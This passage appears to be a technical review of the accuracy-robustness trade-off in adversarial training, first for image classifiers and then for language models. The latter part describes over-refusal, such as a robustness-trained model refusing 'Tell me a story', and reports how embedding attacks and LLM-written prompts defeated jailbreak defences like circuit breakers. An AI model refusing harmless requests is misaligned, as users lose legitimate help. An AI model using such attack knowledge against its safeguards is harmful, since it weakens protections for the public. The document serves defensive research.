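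This count is only a rough guide. The law leaves out constant factors, and photographs probably vary in far fewer than 3,072 independent ways, which would lower the count. The law's theorem also concerns how smoothly a network can fit its training data, so a network with enough weights may still do badly on new pictures. The network that Yang and colleagues trained on the test pictures had about 56 million weights and fitted all 60,000 pictures robustly at 8/255, so networks of that size have enough capacity to fit CIFAR-10.

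A network's size does seem to affect how well it generalises. When Mądry and colleagues made the layers of their CIFAR-10 network ten times as wide, standard accuracy rose from 79.4% to 87.3% with adversarial training, but only from 92.7% to 95.2% with standard training. The loss of standard accuracy from adversarial training therefore fell from 13.3 points to 7.9. The superposition account predicts such a fall, but a larger network could also generalise better for other reasons.

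### Could the search itself be too hard?

A robust classifier might exist, and the data might be enough to identify it, but finding it could take too much computation. *Adversarial Examples from Computational Constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2019) constructs such a task. A simple linear classifier can learn it accurately, and an algorithm with unlimited time could learn it robustly from relatively few examples. But no efficient algorithm can learn it robustly using only approximate averages over the data, a restriction known as the statistical query model. Most practical learning methods could run under this restriction, because gradient descent mainly uses averages.

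Nothing suggests that classifying photographs is as hard as the task Bubeck and colleagues designed, in which they hid the robust pattern. On CIFAR-10, the same kind of gradient descent found much better classifiers when it also had generated pictures to learn from, which is evidence against computational hardness as the main limit. Hardness could still contribute to the remaining gap.

### Is the training objective wrong?

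Adversarial training demands the same answer everywhere within the budget. Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, argue that this makes networks too smooth. Let p(x) be the true probabilities of the labels for a picture x, and f(x) the network's predictions. The usual objective corresponds to the first expression below, and their proposal, SCORE, to the second:

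$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,f(x+\delta)\big),\qquad \max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x+\delta)\,\|\,f(x+\delta)\big).$$

Suppose a blurry picture shows a cat with probability 0.9, and a small change lowers this to 0.6. A network that gives these probabilities has a loss of 0.23 under the usual objective, because the target stays at 0.9 after the change. Flattening the network's predictions can lower this loss but makes them less accurate. Under SCORE, the correct probabilities have a loss of zero. Nobody knows the true probabilities for the altered picture, so Pang and colleagues minimise an upper bound based on a distance between predictions.

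The evidence for SCORE is mixed. On RobustBench, a network trained with SCORE and a million generated pictures has 88.6% standard and 61.0% robust accuracy. TRADES, with the same architecture and number of generated pictures, has 87.3% and 60.7%. Wang, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist++*, tested SCORE on a ResNet-18 without generated pictures. It had higher standard accuracy than ordinary adversarial training (87.7% against 84.3%) but lower robust accuracy under AutoAttack (32.7% against 44.4%). A change of up to 8/255 rarely affects what a clear photograph shows, so the flaw in the usual objective may matter mainly for ambiguous pictures.

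With larger perturbation budgets, requiring a constant answer can be wrong, because the perturbation may change the correct label. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) made small changes to MNIST digits that altered which digit people saw. Adversarially trained networks and networks with a proof of robustness still gave the original answer, which was now wrong. Training against ordinary adversarial examples made this kind of error more common.

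If two images with different labels are less than twice the perturbation budget apart, no classifier can give constant and correct answers within that budget around both. Some networks on MNIST are trained with a budget of 0.4, which requires a distance of at least 0.8, but Yang and colleagues found that the closest digits with different labels are only 0.737 apart. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, the closest pair is more than three times as far apart as required, so this problem can't explain much of the accuracy lost there.

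### Can better training raise both accuracies?

If training methods cause much of the conflict, a better method should raise both standard and robust accuracy without extra training images or a larger network. The table compares recent methods with the baselines used in their papers, on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255. Each cell gives standard accuracy, then robust accuracy, in per cent. Robust accuracy was measured with Adaptive Auto Attack for DPLS and with AutoAttack for the others.

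| Method | Network | Baseline | With the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist | ResNet-18 | 84.32 / 44.37 | 89.09 / 46.07 |
| Generalist | WideResNet-32-10 | 87.32 / 46.11 | 91.03 / 52.91 |
| RAAT | PreActResNet-18 | 82.09 / 50.72 | 82.76 / 51.65 |
| DPLS, on plain adversarial training | WideResNet-28-10 | 87.19 / 51.80 | 87.13 / 54.03 |
| DPLS, on weight perturbation | WideResNet-28-10 | 84.82 / 55.54 | 84.40 / 56.09 |
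| SAFT | ViT-B | 85.04 / 41.16 | 82.55 / 41.61 |

Generalist, the method in *Generalist++*, trains one copy of the network on ordinary pictures and another on attacked ones. A third set of weights, θ_g, follows a running average of the two:

$$\theta_g\leftarrow 0.999\,\theta_g+0.001\,\big(\gamma\,\theta_{\text{attacked}}+(1-\gamma)\,\theta_{\text{ordinary}}\big).$$

After 75 passes through the data, both copies periodically restart from θ_g so they don't drift too far apart. Only θ_g remains at the end, and it is no larger than an ordinary network. Each copy can use its own learning rate and other settings, which joint training on both kinds of image doesn't allow.

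The gains are the largest in the table, but the baselines are weak. *Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports 82.9% standard and 46.7% robust accuracy for ordinary adversarial training of a ResNet-18. Compared with those figures, Generalist is six points higher in standard accuracy but more than half a point lower in robust accuracy. For a WideResNet-28-10, which is similar to the larger network used with Generalist, *Robust Alignment* reports 87.5% and 51.0%. Generalist is still ahead there, by 3.5 points in standard accuracy and 2 points in robust accuracy.

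Part of this lead may come from averaging weights over time, which is built into the method and also helps ordinary adversarial training. On ImageNet, with perturbations of up to 4/255, Generalist raised a ResNet-50's clean accuracy from 64.0% to 65.5% and its robust accuracy from 35.0% to 35.9%, much smaller gains than on CIFAR-10.

RAAT, the method in *Robust Alignment*, starts from an experiment on training pictures close to the decision boundary. The network labels these pictures correctly, but a change of less than 0.8/255 can make it mislabel them. Reducing the perturbation on these pictures barely affected robust accuracy, and a suitable reduction raised standard accuracy. Reducing it on the other pictures badly damaged robustness.

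RAAT therefore uses a smaller, fixed perturbation for pictures near the boundary. It also makes two random views of each picture, v₁ and v₂, attacks both to get v₁′ and v₂′, and penalises the difference between

$$f\big(\lambda v_1'+(1-\lambda)v_2'\big)\quad\text{and}\quad \lambda f(v_1)+(1-\lambda)f(v_2).$$

This encourages the network's predictions to change gradually between the views instead of staying constant, a goal close to that of Pang and colleagues.

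RAAT's baseline, ReBAT, already averages weights and limits overfitting, so this is a harder test than Generalist's. Standard and robust accuracy rose by 0.7 and 0.9 points on CIFAR-10 and by 0.8 and 0.5 points on CIFAR-100. In the same comparison, adversarial training with weight averaging alone had 83.5% standard and 49.9% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, so RAAT doesn't beat every simpler method on both measures.

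DPLS, from Lee and colleagues, reduces memorisation of hard pictures while keeping them in the training set. In normal training, the target probability for the correct label is 1. DPLS lowers this target for pictures the network often misclassified earlier in training, and leaves it unchanged for the easiest ones. Adding DPLS to plain adversarial training raised robust accuracy by 2.2 points and left standard accuracy almost the same. Adding it to adversarial weight perturbation, which also trains the network to withstand small changes to its weights, raised robust accuracy by only 0.6 points and lowered standard accuracy by 0.4 points. On CIFAR-100, adding it to TRADES raised standard accuracy from 60.8% to 63.3% and robust accuracy from 28.1% to 29.7%.

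*Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (Wang, Ding and Wang, 2026) uses a method called SAFT to test whether networks lose accuracy because adversarial training changes weights unnecessarily. The experiment started from a transformer with 96.3% standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 and no robustness. During adversarial training, 5% of its weights received 68% of the total gradient. Updating only a small set of these high-gradient weights gave slightly more robust accuracy than updating all the weights, but 2.5 points less standard accuracy. With the TRADES loss instead, standard accuracy rose by 0.8 points and robust accuracy fell by 0.3. Leaving more than 95% of the original weights untouched therefore did not preserve the original accuracy, and Wang, Ding and Wang acknowledge that their method doesn't eliminate the trade-off.

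## How much accuracy do robust models give up today?

On RobustBench, the most robust CIFAR-10 network has a standard accuracy of 93.68%, 1.1 points below the standardly trained network on the same list. In 2018 the difference was 7.6 points. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) describe the most robust network in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. The table gives percentages for an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, with robust accuracy measured under AutoAttack.

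| Year | Training | Extra pictures | Standard | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | Standard | None | 94.78 | 0.00 |
| 2018 | Mądry and colleagues | None | 87.14 | 44.04 |
| 2019 | TRADES | None | 84.92 | 53.08 |
| 2019 | Carmon and colleagues | 500,000 photographs | 89.69 | 59.53 |
| 2023 | Wang, Pang and colleagues | 50 million generated | 93.25 | 70.69 |
| 2024 | Bartoldson and colleagues | 300 million generated | 93.68 | 73.71 |

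Robust accuracy rose by almost 30 points in six years and standard accuracy rose by more than six, so neither figure is a fixed limit. Much of the improvement depended on extra images, which adversarial training needs more than standard training does. Among networks trained without extra images, real or generated, the highest robust accuracy is 58.09%. That network's standard accuracy is 86.10%, a point lower than that of Mądry and colleagues' 2018 network. The leaderboard has no entries after 2024, so it may miss later gains.

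The 1.1-point loss understates how much accuracy is given up for robustness, because the robust network is far larger than the standard WideResNet-28-10 and was also trained on generated images. The robust WideResNet-28-10 that Wang, Pang and colleagues trained has 92.44% standard accuracy, 2.3 points below the standard network.

The loss in accuracy also depends heavily on the task. With an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, the most robust CIFAR-10 network has 95.54% standard and 84.97% robust accuracy, both higher than the standard network's in the table. On CIFAR-100, the most robust network on RobustBench has 75.22% standard and 42.66% robust accuracy. On RobustBench's ImageNet list, with a budget of 4/255, a large vision transformer, Swin-L, ranks first with 78.62% standard and 59.68% robust accuracy.

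That standard accuracy is higher than the 76.52% of the list's ResNet-50 with standard training, but a ResNet-50 is a much smaller network. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 has a standard accuracy of only 64.02%, which is 12.5 points lower than with standard training.

Small differences between ImageNet scores mean little. RobustBench uses 5,000 ImageNet pictures, so the winner's lead of 0.12 points over another Swin-L amounts to six pictures. Reznik and colleagues list that other Swin-L at 62.3% robust accuracy on a different sample of 1,000 pictures, compared with 59.56% on RobustBench.

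Adversarial training can also reduce accuracy on degraded pictures. Croce and colleagues tested networks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures with thick artificial fog added. A standard network labelled 74.4% correctly, while three adversarially trained networks labelled between 22.0% and 38.8% correctly. Fog is an unfavourable case, however, and adversarial training improves average accuracy across many kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur.

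### Which standard network is the right comparison?

Papers on new defences usually report the robust network's standard accuracy but not that of a comparable standard network. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 networks from RobustBench with four reference points: the best standard network on Papers with Code (a public collection of results), the median network there, the best standard network up to the year the robust one appeared, and a standard network with the same architecture.

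The table gives the mean loss of standard accuracy in percentage points. For some architectures, Bunzel found no published standard accuracy and used that of a related network, so the last two columns show the results with and without these approximate matches.

| Task | Robust networks | Best standard network | Median standard network | Same architecture, all matches | Same architecture, exact matches only |
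|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 12.0 | 11.4 | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 7.7 | 7.1 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 29.5 | 24.3 | 17.5 | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 17.9 | 9.5 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

The comparison with the best network matters to someone who could deploy any network, but it mixes the effect of adversarial training with differences in architecture and data. The best ImageNet network in the comparison, with 91.0% accuracy, is CoCa, which was trained on a vast collection of captioned pictures. Bunzel also computed the losses without networks that used extra data, but CoCa is still the reference there, so the filter evidently failed. Comparing networks from the same year changes almost nothing, since standard networks had already reached 99.5% on CIFAR-10 by 2020.

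The comparison within an architecture comes closer to isolating the effect of adversarial training, but 94 of the 184 matches are approximate. For example, Bunzel compares a WideResNet-70-16 with a standard WideResNet-40-8. On CIFAR-100, this comparison seems to use the standard model's CIFAR-10 accuracy by mistake. *VanillaBench* lists one robust WideResNet-70-16 with 75.13% standard accuracy as 20.21 points below its baseline. That implies a baseline of 95.34%, which is exactly the WideResNet-40-8's accuracy on CIFAR-10. A standard WideResNet-28-10 reaches only 80.75% on CIFAR-100.

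This mix-up would explain why approximate matches raise the mean accuracy loss on CIFAR-100 from 14.0 points to 17.5. The exact matches are more trustworthy, although CIFAR-100 has only ten of them. Some figure captions are also wrong. For example, the highest standard accuracy of any robust CIFAR-10 network is given as 64% in one caption, which is inconsistent with the tables.

Even a correct average would poorly reflect today's models, because it covers networks from 2018 to 2024. Four of the 98 CIFAR-10 networks have less than 2% robust accuracy, and one of them, ClusTR, has none. The largest accuracy loss, 54.8 points, comes from a small network designed for provable robustness. For the ten most robust networks, the mean accuracy loss relative to the best standard network is 5.9 points on CIFAR-10, 13.1 on ImageNet, and 21.2 on CIFAR-100.

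The most robust WideResNet-28-10 on each CIFAR leaderboard gives a better estimate for current methods. It is less accurate than Bunzel's baselines for the same architecture by 3.8 points on CIFAR-10 and 6.9 on CIFAR-100, about half the average loss on each dataset. These figures may underestimate the loss, because the robust networks were trained on tens of millions of generated images that were not used to train the standard ones. The ImageNet baselines are also somewhat low, because many come from networks trained with older methods.

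Robust networks give up less accuracy on ImageNet than they used to. In 2019 the robust networks averaged 62.6%, while the best standard network reached 87.5%. By 2024 the figures were 77.4% and 91.0%, so the gap had shrunk from 25 points to less than 14. Part of this improvement came from switching to larger and newer architectures.

### Averaging an accurate network with a robust one

A single network need not do both jobs. A mixed classifier runs an accurate network and a robust network on the same picture and averages the probabilities they give each class c:

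$$p_{\text{mix}}(c)=(1-\alpha)\,p_{\text{acc}}(c)+\alpha\,p_{\text{rob}}(c).$$

The weight α lies between 0.5 and 1. Bai, Anderson and colleagues (2023) developed this approach in *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing*.

An attacker can easily make the accurate network 100% certain of a wrong class, which adds 1 − α to that class's total. The right class still wins if the robust network gives it a lead of more than

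$$\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}$$

over the wrong one. If α were 0.5, the lead would have to exceed 1, which is impossible for probabilities. If α is 0.8, a lead of 0.25 is enough. Averaging the raw scores would give no such protection, because an attacker could raise a score without limit.

Suppose α is 0.8 and an attacker has altered a picture of a cat. The robust network gives "cat" 60% and "dog" 20%, and the accurate network gives "dog" 100%. The mixture gives "cat" 48% and "dog" 36%, so the answer is still right. Now suppose the picture is unaltered, but the robust network wrongly gives "dog" 45% and "cat" 35%. If the accurate network gives "cat" 100%, the mixture again gives "cat" 48% and "dog" 36%, so the accurate network has corrected the mistake.

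Corrections of this kind don't reduce robust accuracy, because a picture that the robust network mislabels without an attack already counts as a failure under attack. Since the classifier can't identify these pictures directly, it has to rely on the robust network's confidence to decide when to use the fragile network's label instead. That confidence should be high when the robust network is right, even under attack, and low when it is wrong.

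Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024) found this pattern in many adversarially trained networks when they developed *MixedNUTS*, a later mixed classifier. Standard networks, by contrast, often assign higher confidence to a wrong answer under attack than to a right answer on an ordinary image.

Adaptive smoothing, the 2023 method, sets α separately for each picture. A small mixing network, based on a detector of attacked pictures, raises α when a picture appears to have been attacked. An attacker can also try to fool this network, so its training included attacks on the whole system. It could still fail against a kind of attack missing from its training, as detectors often do.

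MixedNUTS has no mixing network and keeps α fixed. It treats the accurate network's answer as 100% certain in every case, so that the confidence of that network no longer matters. It then exaggerates the differences in the robust network's confidence. Let z be the robust network's score for a class, after rescaling so that the scores for each picture have mean 0 and variance 1. MixedNUTS replaces z by

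$$s\cdot\mathrm{sign}(u)\,|u|^{p},\qquad u=\mathrm{GELU}(z+c),$$

where GELU is a smooth version of the ReLU. On CIFAR-10, s is 5, p is 4, c is −1.1 and α is 0.999.

With these settings, a class with z = 2.8 gets a new score of about 35, and so nearly all of the probability. If no class has a z above 1.3, all ten new scores lie within 0.005 of zero. The classes then almost tie, so the accurate network determines the answer even though its weight is only 0.1%.

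A search over 512 combinations sets s, p and c. For each combination, the search sets α so that the mixture keeps nearly all of the robust network's correct answers under attack (98.5% for the CIFAR datasets). It then chooses the combination with which the mixture could correct the most mistakes that the robust network makes on unattacked pictures. The search takes seconds once an attack has run on a small set of pictures, and neither network needs further training.

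The table gives standard accuracy, then robust accuracy, in per cent. MixedNUTS combines the two networks in the middle columns. Adaptive smoothing used the same two networks on CIFAR-100 but a slightly weaker robust network on CIFAR-10.

| Dataset | Accurate network | Robust network | Adaptive smoothing | MixedNUTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 98.50 / 0.00 | 93.27 / 71.07 | 95.23 / 68.06 | 95.19 / 69.71 |
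| CIFAR-100 | 91.38 / 0.00 | 75.22 / 42.67 | 85.21 / 38.72 | 83.08 / 41.80 |
| ImageNet | 86.18 / 0.00 | 78.92 / 59.56 | – | 81.48 / 58.50 |

Compared with its robust network alone, MixedNUTS gains 1.9 points of standard accuracy on CIFAR-10, 7.9 on CIFAR-100 and 2.6 on ImageNet, and loses about one point of robust accuracy on each. Adaptive smoothing gains more on CIFAR-100 but loses four points of robust accuracy there.

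Mixing also requires more computation, because both networks have to process every image. MixedNUTS needs 25% more computation than its robust network alone on CIFAR-10, 39% more on CIFAR-100 and twice as much on ImageNet. It also has nearly twice as many weights.

Some of the gain comes from the accurate network's pretraining on large collections of other pictures, but mixing seems to help even without it. Bai and colleagues tested this on 1,000 pictures by mixing two CIFAR-10 networks of the same design, one with standard training and one trained with TRADES at β = 6. The mixtures had better combinations of standard and robust accuracy than single TRADES networks with smaller values of β. A single TRADES network as large as the mixture did no better than the original TRADES network, although its training schedule may not have suited its size.

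A defence has no useful gradient where it treats one network's answer as 100% certain, which is a reason to doubt its measured robustness. Bai and colleagues therefore built a smooth substitute for MixedNUTS and used its gradients to attack the real system. When they left out part of the substitute, accuracy under attack on CIFAR-100 was 42.97%, and Square Attack found 12 vulnerable images that the gradient-based attacks had missed. With the full substitute, accuracy fell to 41.80% and Square Attack found no additional ones. The accurate network's small weight is another reason to believe the result, since all the robustness has to come from an ordinary adversarially trained network.

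MixedNUTS is less accurate than the accurate network it contains, by 3.3 points on CIFAR-10, 8.3 on CIFAR-100 and 4.7 on ImageNet. The robust network alone loses 5.2, 16.2 and 7.3 points, so mixing recovers between a third and a half of the lost accuracy. Because the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues applies to mixtures as well as single networks, the single networks were probably some way short of any limit that photographs impose on the accuracy of robust models.

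### What would more computation achieve?

Bartoldson and colleagues reached 73.71% by studying how to divide computation between a larger network and more training pictures. They trained WideResNets with 6 to 316 million weights on 5 to 100 million generated pictures of varying quality. Then they fitted a formula, known as a scaling law, to the loss on test pictures. For a network with N weights and D training pictures, one version is

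$$L=\frac{A}{N^{a}}+\frac{B\,(1+F)^{\zeta}}{D^{b}}+E\,(1+F)^{\epsilon}.$$

F is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures how far the statistics of the generated pictures are from those of real ones and is zero for a perfect match. The other letters on the right are constants fitted to the results. Enlarging the network reduces the term with N, and adding pictures reduces the term with D. Only better pictures can lower the last term, however large the network and the dataset become.

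According to the fit, the network and the dataset should grow at about the same rate, so a hundred times as much computation calls for roughly ten times as many weights and ten times as many images. By this measure, the previous leading method used too large a network. With the same amount of computation, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network with 79 million weights on more images and reached 71.59%, compared with 70.69% for the older network with 267 million. A network half the ideal size needs only about 10% more training computation to reach the same loss, and it runs faster once trained.

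The record of 73.71% took more computation, over 10²¹ arithmetic operations. Scaling up further looks much less promising. The formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with unlimited computation and perfect generated images. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end GPUs.

That estimate is rough because it extends the trend to almost a billion times the computation of the record network. The experiments covered one dataset, one family of networks and one training method based on TRADES. A better method could change the constants, and possibly the ceiling. A second way of fitting the data gave a minimum loss of 0.52 instead of 0.48. The loss in the formula combines errors on ordinary and attacked pictures, so the law doesn't predict how the gap in standard accuracy would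 change with scale.

### Attacked pictures that people misread

Robust accuracy might level off because some attacked pictures no longer match their labels. To check, Bartoldson and colleagues collected the 2,629 attacked test pictures that had fooled their record-setting network. Three team members labelled them, as did GPT-4, an OpenAI language model that can interpret pictures. The three people then labelled the originals.

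On average, the people labelled about 64% of the attacked pictures correctly. They did about 25% better on the originals, so most of their mistakes were due to the attack rather than the low resolution of CIFAR pictures. If they had also been right about the 7,371 attacked pictures that the network got right, their accuracy on the whole test set would have been 90.46%. Under the same assumption, GPT-4's would have been 85.31%.

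Bartoldson and colleagues counted a picture as valid if at least two of the four judges labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. The other 727 pictures, 7.3% of the test set, were invalid. For 39% of these, most of the judges gave the same wrong answer as the network, because the attack had in effect turned the picture into one of a different animal or vehicle. The rest showed nothing recognizable.

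Other work has found similar changes. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026), an attack on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network made it mistake boats for cars by adding parts that look like wheels. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) reports that attacks within the 8/255 budget on a multi-resolution CIFAR-100 network "not infrequently" changed what people saw, for example from a house to a road. The paper gives no count, so it is weaker evidence than the study by Bartoldson and colleagues.

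These findings are compatible with the wide gaps Yang and colleagues measured between classes, because a picture can look like a car without matching any car in the dataset, especially when it is only 32 pixels wide.

The agreement between the predicted ceiling and the human score is suggestive, but it could be a coincidence. The study tested only three people, all from the research team. They also faced an easier test than the network, because the attack searched for changes that would fool the network, not them. A similar attack aimed at people would presumably lower their score further.

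The human score also depends on which network the attacker targets, because changes designed against a robust network mislead people far more often than changes designed against a standard one. The 90% figure is therefore not fixed for the dataset, and the share of invalid pictures in these tests may rise as networks become more robust.

### What should the target be?

A score of 100% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 would not be desirable, because a network that responded as people do would score lower. Perturbations of that size can make a picture of a boat look like a car, and a network with a perfect score would have to keep answering "boat". Tramèr and colleagues found this kind of excessive stability on MNIST.

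When Bartoldson and colleagues removed the 727 invalid pictures, their network's robust accuracy rose from 73.71% to 79.49%, and the estimate for people rose from 90.46% to 96.46%. The network was about 17 points behind people both before and after the removal. Invalid pictures are a reason not to expect a perfect score, but they don't explain why networks do worse than people.

The revised test set would not be a fair way to compare this network with others. This network got all 727 pictures wrong, so removing them could only raise its score. An attack on another network would alter the same photographs differently, and might leave some of the 727 recognisable while making others unrecognisable. A fair comparison would need people to check the attacked pictures for each network separately, or an attack that never changes what a picture shows. Bartoldson and colleagues favour developing such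 attacks.

Early results from Bartoldson and colleagues suggest that the attacks used in adversarial training also produce invalid pictures. If an attack makes a picture of a boat look like a car, adversarial training still teaches the network to label it a boat. Some of the standard accuracy that robust networks lose could come from training on these wrong labels, in which case an attack that preserved what pictures show would recover it.

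## Do language models show the same dependence and the same cost?

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Developers train chat models to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help making weapons. An attacker usually tries to word a prompt so that the model answers anyway, which researchers call a jailbreak. The usual failure is therefore a harmful answer rather than a wrong label.

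Text has no obvious counterpart to the budget ε. An attacker can replace a token but cannot change it by 3%. The number of replacements doesn't show whether the meaning has changed either, since adding "not" can reverse a sentence, while a complete rewording can preserve its meaning. Jailbreak research mostly drops the requirement that changes be small. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) explains that the model should avoid harmful output whatever the prompt.

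For language models, two measures replace standard accuracy. The first is general capability, measured by tests such as MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects) and MT-Bench (scored replies in conversation). The second is how often the model answers harmless requests. XSTest measures this with requests that only sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process. Refusing them is called over-refusal.

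Evaluations of language models report the share of attacks resisted instead of robust accuracy. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this figure holds only for a fixed set of attacks, because an exact measurement would require checking every permitted text. As with images, a better attack can only lower the figure.

Testing language models also adds a source of error that image tests don't have, because each answer must be judged harmful or harmless, usually by another language model. For *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people checked 6,642 answers that one such judge had flagged as harmful, and apparently agreed with it on only 1,437. On a balanced set of answers, other judges did little better than chance. Repeated attempts make the problem worse. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, an attacker who gets 100 harmless answers has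 a 63% chance of at least one false success.

### Perturbing the activations

Adversarial training needs a fresh attack for every example, and searching for the worst text takes a lot of computation. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ ways to add 20 tokens to a prompt. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) avoided this search by perturbing the embeddings, the vectors into which a model converts its tokens. These vectors are continuous, so PGD works on them. One attack took 20 passes through the network, compared with 2,570 for an earlier method that searched for real tokens. The perturbed vectors match no actual text, but training against them also made the models more robust to attacks that use real text.

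Latent adversarial training perturbs activations deeper in the network, using the same min-max objective as training on perturbed hidden features in image networks. The attacker adds δ to the output of the early layers g to raise the loss on the desired answer y, which is usually a refusal. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, gave the attacker a more specific aim. For each harmful request they supplied a harmful answer ỹ, and the attacker looks for the perturbation δ* that makes it most likely. With h for the later layers, the objective becomes

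$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\big[L\big(h(g(x)+\delta^*),\,y\big)\big],\qquad \delta^*=\arg\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}L\big(h(g(x)+\delta),\,\tilde y\big).$$

In the jailbreak experiments, Sheshadri and colleagues also adjusted the weights to make the harmful answer less likely even under the perturbation δ*. They perturbed four layers at once, but only at the prompt's tokens. To try to preserve the model's usefulness, they penalized changes to its predictions in ordinary conversations.

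They tested the method on Llama-3-8B, an 8-billion-weight model published by Meta. Averaged over six tests, the attack success rate was 19.6% for the original model, 6.0% after ordinary refusal training, and 1.8% when training also perturbed the embeddings and activations. MMLU accuracy fell from 63.8% to 61.3%, and the model still answered 99.8% of a set of harmless requests. Most of the reduction in attack success came from refusal training alone, and this experiment didn't separate the effect of perturbing activations from that of perturbing embeddings.

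### Redirecting harmful states

Circuit breakers, from Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, need no attacks during training. The method starts from the idea that many different prompts can lead to a harmful answer, but that the model must pass through similar internal states to write it. Training uses a frozen copy of the original model, with representation r₀, and a copy that learns, with representation r. On text containing harmful answers, it minimises the rerouting loss,

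$$\mathcal L_{\text{reroute}}=\max\big(0,\ \cos(r(x),\,r_0(x))\big),$$

and on ordinary conversations it minimises the retain loss,

$$\mathcal L_{\text{retain}}=\|r(x)-r_0(x)\|_2 .$$

The two copies start out identical, so the cosine begins at 1. It reaches zero when the new representation is at right angles to the old one, and the later layers can no longer use it to continue the harmful answer. Training puts all the weight on the rerouting term at first and ends with equal weight on both terms.

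A robust image encoder's representation barely changes under attack, whereas a circuit breaker is meant to change a language model's representation drastically once a harmful answer begins. Zou and colleagues state that their method would not protect an image classifier, where no label is harmful in itself.

The table gives their results for two models. The attack success rate is an average over ten settings, one of them without an attack. The last column is the share of ordinary user requests that the model refused.

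| Model | MT-Bench (out of 10) | Knowledge and reasoning, % | Attack success, % | Refusals, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, original | 7.60 | 65.4 | 76.7 | 2.0 |
| Mistral-7B, circuit breakers | 7.53 | 65.4 | 9.8 | 3.4 |
| Llama-3-8B, original | 8.05 | 68.8 | 38.1 | 2.2 |
| Llama-3-8B, circuit breakers | 8.00 | 68.3 | 3.8 | 6.2 |

Capability barely changed, which Zou and colleagues presented as a break with the trade-off known from images. But refusals on Llama-3-8B nearly tripled.

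### Stronger tests

In the original results, an attack with no limit on how far it could move the embeddings succeeded only 9.6% of the time against Llama-3-8B with circuit breakers. By Athalye and colleagues' rule for image defences, an unlimited attack that often fails is a weak attack, so there was reason to doubt this figure. Schwinn and Geisler (2024) improved the attack in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, and it then succeeded every time. This disproves the original figure but doesn't show how well the defence handles real text, because the attack requires the model's weights and also succeeded every time against models without circuit breakers.

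Hu and colleagues tested defences with real text in 2026. They tried five kinds of attack on Llama-3-8B with 100 harmful requests, and counted a request as a failure if any attack succeeded. Figures are percentages.

| Defence | Requests with a failure | MMLU | XSTest requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 63.8 | 66.0 |
| Perturbed embeddings | 88 | 63.7 | 46.4 |
| Latent adversarial training | 94 | 61.9 | 44.4 |
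| Circuit breakers | 94 | 63.6 | 67.2 |
| DAT | 36 | 63.9 | 46.4 |

The most successful attack used a second language model to write natural-sounding prompts. None of the other attacks succeeded more than 15% of the time against latent adversarial training, though one reached 56% against circuit breakers. Hu and colleagues conclude that earlier training covered the area around each training prompt well but missed most of the ways people could phrase a request.

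DAT, the paper's own method, generates varied prompts with the second model, then perturbs their embeddings. It leads partly because the strongest attack in the test generates prompts the same way DAT's training does. The absolute failure rates may also be too high for every method, since the test used the same judge that flagged the answers in *A Coin Flip for Safety*.

### The cost appears as refusals

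In the table, MMLU accuracy changed by at most two points, but three of the four defences reduced the share of XSTest requests answered by about 20 points. The fourth, circuit breakers, is not informative because its training data included XSTest. Sheshadri and colleagues' 99.8% result had suggested almost no over-refusal, but their harmless requests were evidently easier than those in XSTest. More recent defences show a similar pattern. In *Constitutional adapters* (2026), changes to a model's activations raised refusals of harmless prompts by 10 to 18 points. These changes barely affected general knowledge and mathematics, but some reduced performance in coding and tool use.

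Capability tests can fail to detect that a model has started refusing harmless requests. Xhonneux and colleagues examined a model that had been trained to resist text attacks. It refused "Tell me a story" but complied when asked politely. The harmful requests in its training data were mostly commands, so it had learned to refuse commands. Its scores on standard tests looked normal because those tests usually leave out the formatting that marks a prompt as part of a chat.

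They also trained seven versions of one small model with different settings, including different perturbation budgets. Larger budgets made the model more robust but lowered its MMLU scores, and at the extreme it was robust but useless. In TRADES, β controls the same kind of trade-off.

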